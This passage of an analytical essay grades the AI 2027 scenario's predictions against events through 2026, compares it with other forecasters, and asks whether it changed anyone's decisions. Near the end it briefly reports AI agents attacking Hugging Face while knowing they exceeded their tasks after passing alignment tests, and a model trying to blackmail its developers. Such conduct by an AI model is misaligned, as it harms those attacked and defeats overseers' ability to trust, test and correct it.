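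An earlier check by another outsider shows how easily counting predictions can make the scenario look more accurate than it was. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded in October 2025 that progress was only about a month behind, and that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. But a month was a large part of the time that had passed. If events took six months to cover five months of the scenario, they moved at 83% of the predicted pace, a larger shortfall than "weeks, not months" suggests. The best score on SWE-bench Verified also hadn't reached the predicted 85% even by the end of the year.

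A hit rate of about half isn't unusual for published AI predictions. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions in each edition and grades them in the next. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partly right prediction counts as half a hit. We can't use these figures to rank the report against *AI 2027*, because the two sets of predictions weren't equally hard and a prediction that is "on track" hasn't necessarily come true.

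### What other forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who predict AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared some of the panel's forecasts and his own with events up to October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
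| FrontierMath score (difficult mathematics) by the end of 2026 | Todd said 32%, more than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) by the end of 2026 | Todd said 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% task length by the end of 2026 | Most said 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most said 4% | 5.7% |
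| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters said $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. He also describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of those, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof.

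This poor result for the superforecasters shows the value of scoring forecasts. We can see their mistake only because they gave numbers and dates. Otherwise, their success with questions about politics might have persuaded people to trust them on AI as well.

The five misses in the table are related, however. As Todd explains, AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. A forecaster who expected it to slow would have been wrong on many questions at once. The table also leaves out AI's effects on economic growth and employment, which have not yet been large, as most forecasters predicted.

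Compared with these other forecasts, *AI 2027* does well. Todd calls it one of the most accurate, relying on the team's estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it predicted. It erred in the other direction on revenue, expecting the largest AI company to have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the panel answered set questions while the team chose its own, so the comparison is better evidence of whose general expectations were close than of who forecasts better.

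The AI Digest survey of 421 people is a fairer test on some points because its questions were fixed for everybody. The median forecaster was nearly exact on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills (1.1 against an actual 1.13), and too low on OSWorld, a test of using a computer (60% against 72.6%). Like the *AI 2027* team, the forecasters expected far more public concern than there was. They thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

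Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise three of its risk ratings. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to mean much. Epoch AI wrote its analysis with AI Digest and AI Futures Project, so this comparison isn't entirely independent either.

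Forecasters who grade their own yearly predictions have the same problem with wording as the *AI 2027* team. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check, finds AI well ahead of the author's expectations in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics and video. The author had predicted that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI had proved new results, but people doubted that it could explain them well enough for a journal, so the author called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit".

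### Did it help anyone prepare?

Planners in the Shell tradition would ask whether *AI 2027* led readers to make different decisions, notice events sooner or think of questions they had missed. The team had a similar aim alongside accuracy. *AI 2027* says its authors "hope to spark a broad conversation about where we’re headed".

About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks. According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report that draws on the Washington Post, Vice President Vance said in 2025 that he had read the scenario and was seriously worried. This goes further than earlier reports that he had appeared to refer to it. But the tportal report doesn't name any decision that Vance made differently as a result.

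Some of the publicity also came from people close to the team. On the day *AI 2027* came out, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) urged everyone from policymakers to the general public to absorb the scenario and see the need for immediate action. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, had founded that organisation. It already wanted action on AI risks, so its enthusiasm doesn't show that *AI 2027* changed anyone's mind.

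Kokotajlo has had access to lawmakers, and testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He asked for much more openness from AI companies and proposed that they spend less of their computing power on automating AI research. He also gave a 50% chance that they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028, which is closer to a scorable forecast than most of *AI 2027*. But he didn't mention the scenario in his opening statement. He dwelt on a recent attack by about a thousand AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the senators may have been interested mainly in that.

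Congress's growing interest in advanced AI had several causes, so it's easy to give *AI 2027* too much credit for it. In June 2025, less than three months after the scenario was published, members of Congress at a hearing on China asked about superintelligence, loss of control and AI systems that automate AI research, which are the scenario's main themes. But Transformer's report on the hearing, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, mentions other influences and not the scenario. These include a witness whose testimony impressed several members, and an experiment in which an Anthropic model had tried to blackmail its developers.

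There is better evidence that AI 2027 raised new questions than that it led to new decisions. The creator of the tracker says that the scenario turned his vague worries into claims he could check, and he then spent a year checking them. Forecasters at FutureSearch built their own versions of the team's models and had to explain why they expected slower progress. They cited research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. A business commentary in Observer compared the economy in the scenario with what had happened, and argued that the team had neglected the question of how companies will train future senior staff if AI does the work of junior staff. It also called the date of AGI the wrong thing for companies to plan around, which is very close to what Wack told Shell's managers about forecasts.

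These effects on how people think are real, but the people affected were already interested in AI, and three examples can't show how common such effects are. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a government or company preparing for something earlier because of *AI 2027*.

The attack on Hugging Face would be a good place to look for one. Kokotajlo testified that the agents knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks, and that they had earlier received reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. *AI 2027* had described both problems more than a year before. An investigator could ask AI companies which controls they had introduced on their own agents before the attack, who had proposed them and why. If staff who had read the scenario or played the team's war games had pushed for those controls sooner than their colleagues, that would be the kind of result Shell's planners hoped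 for.
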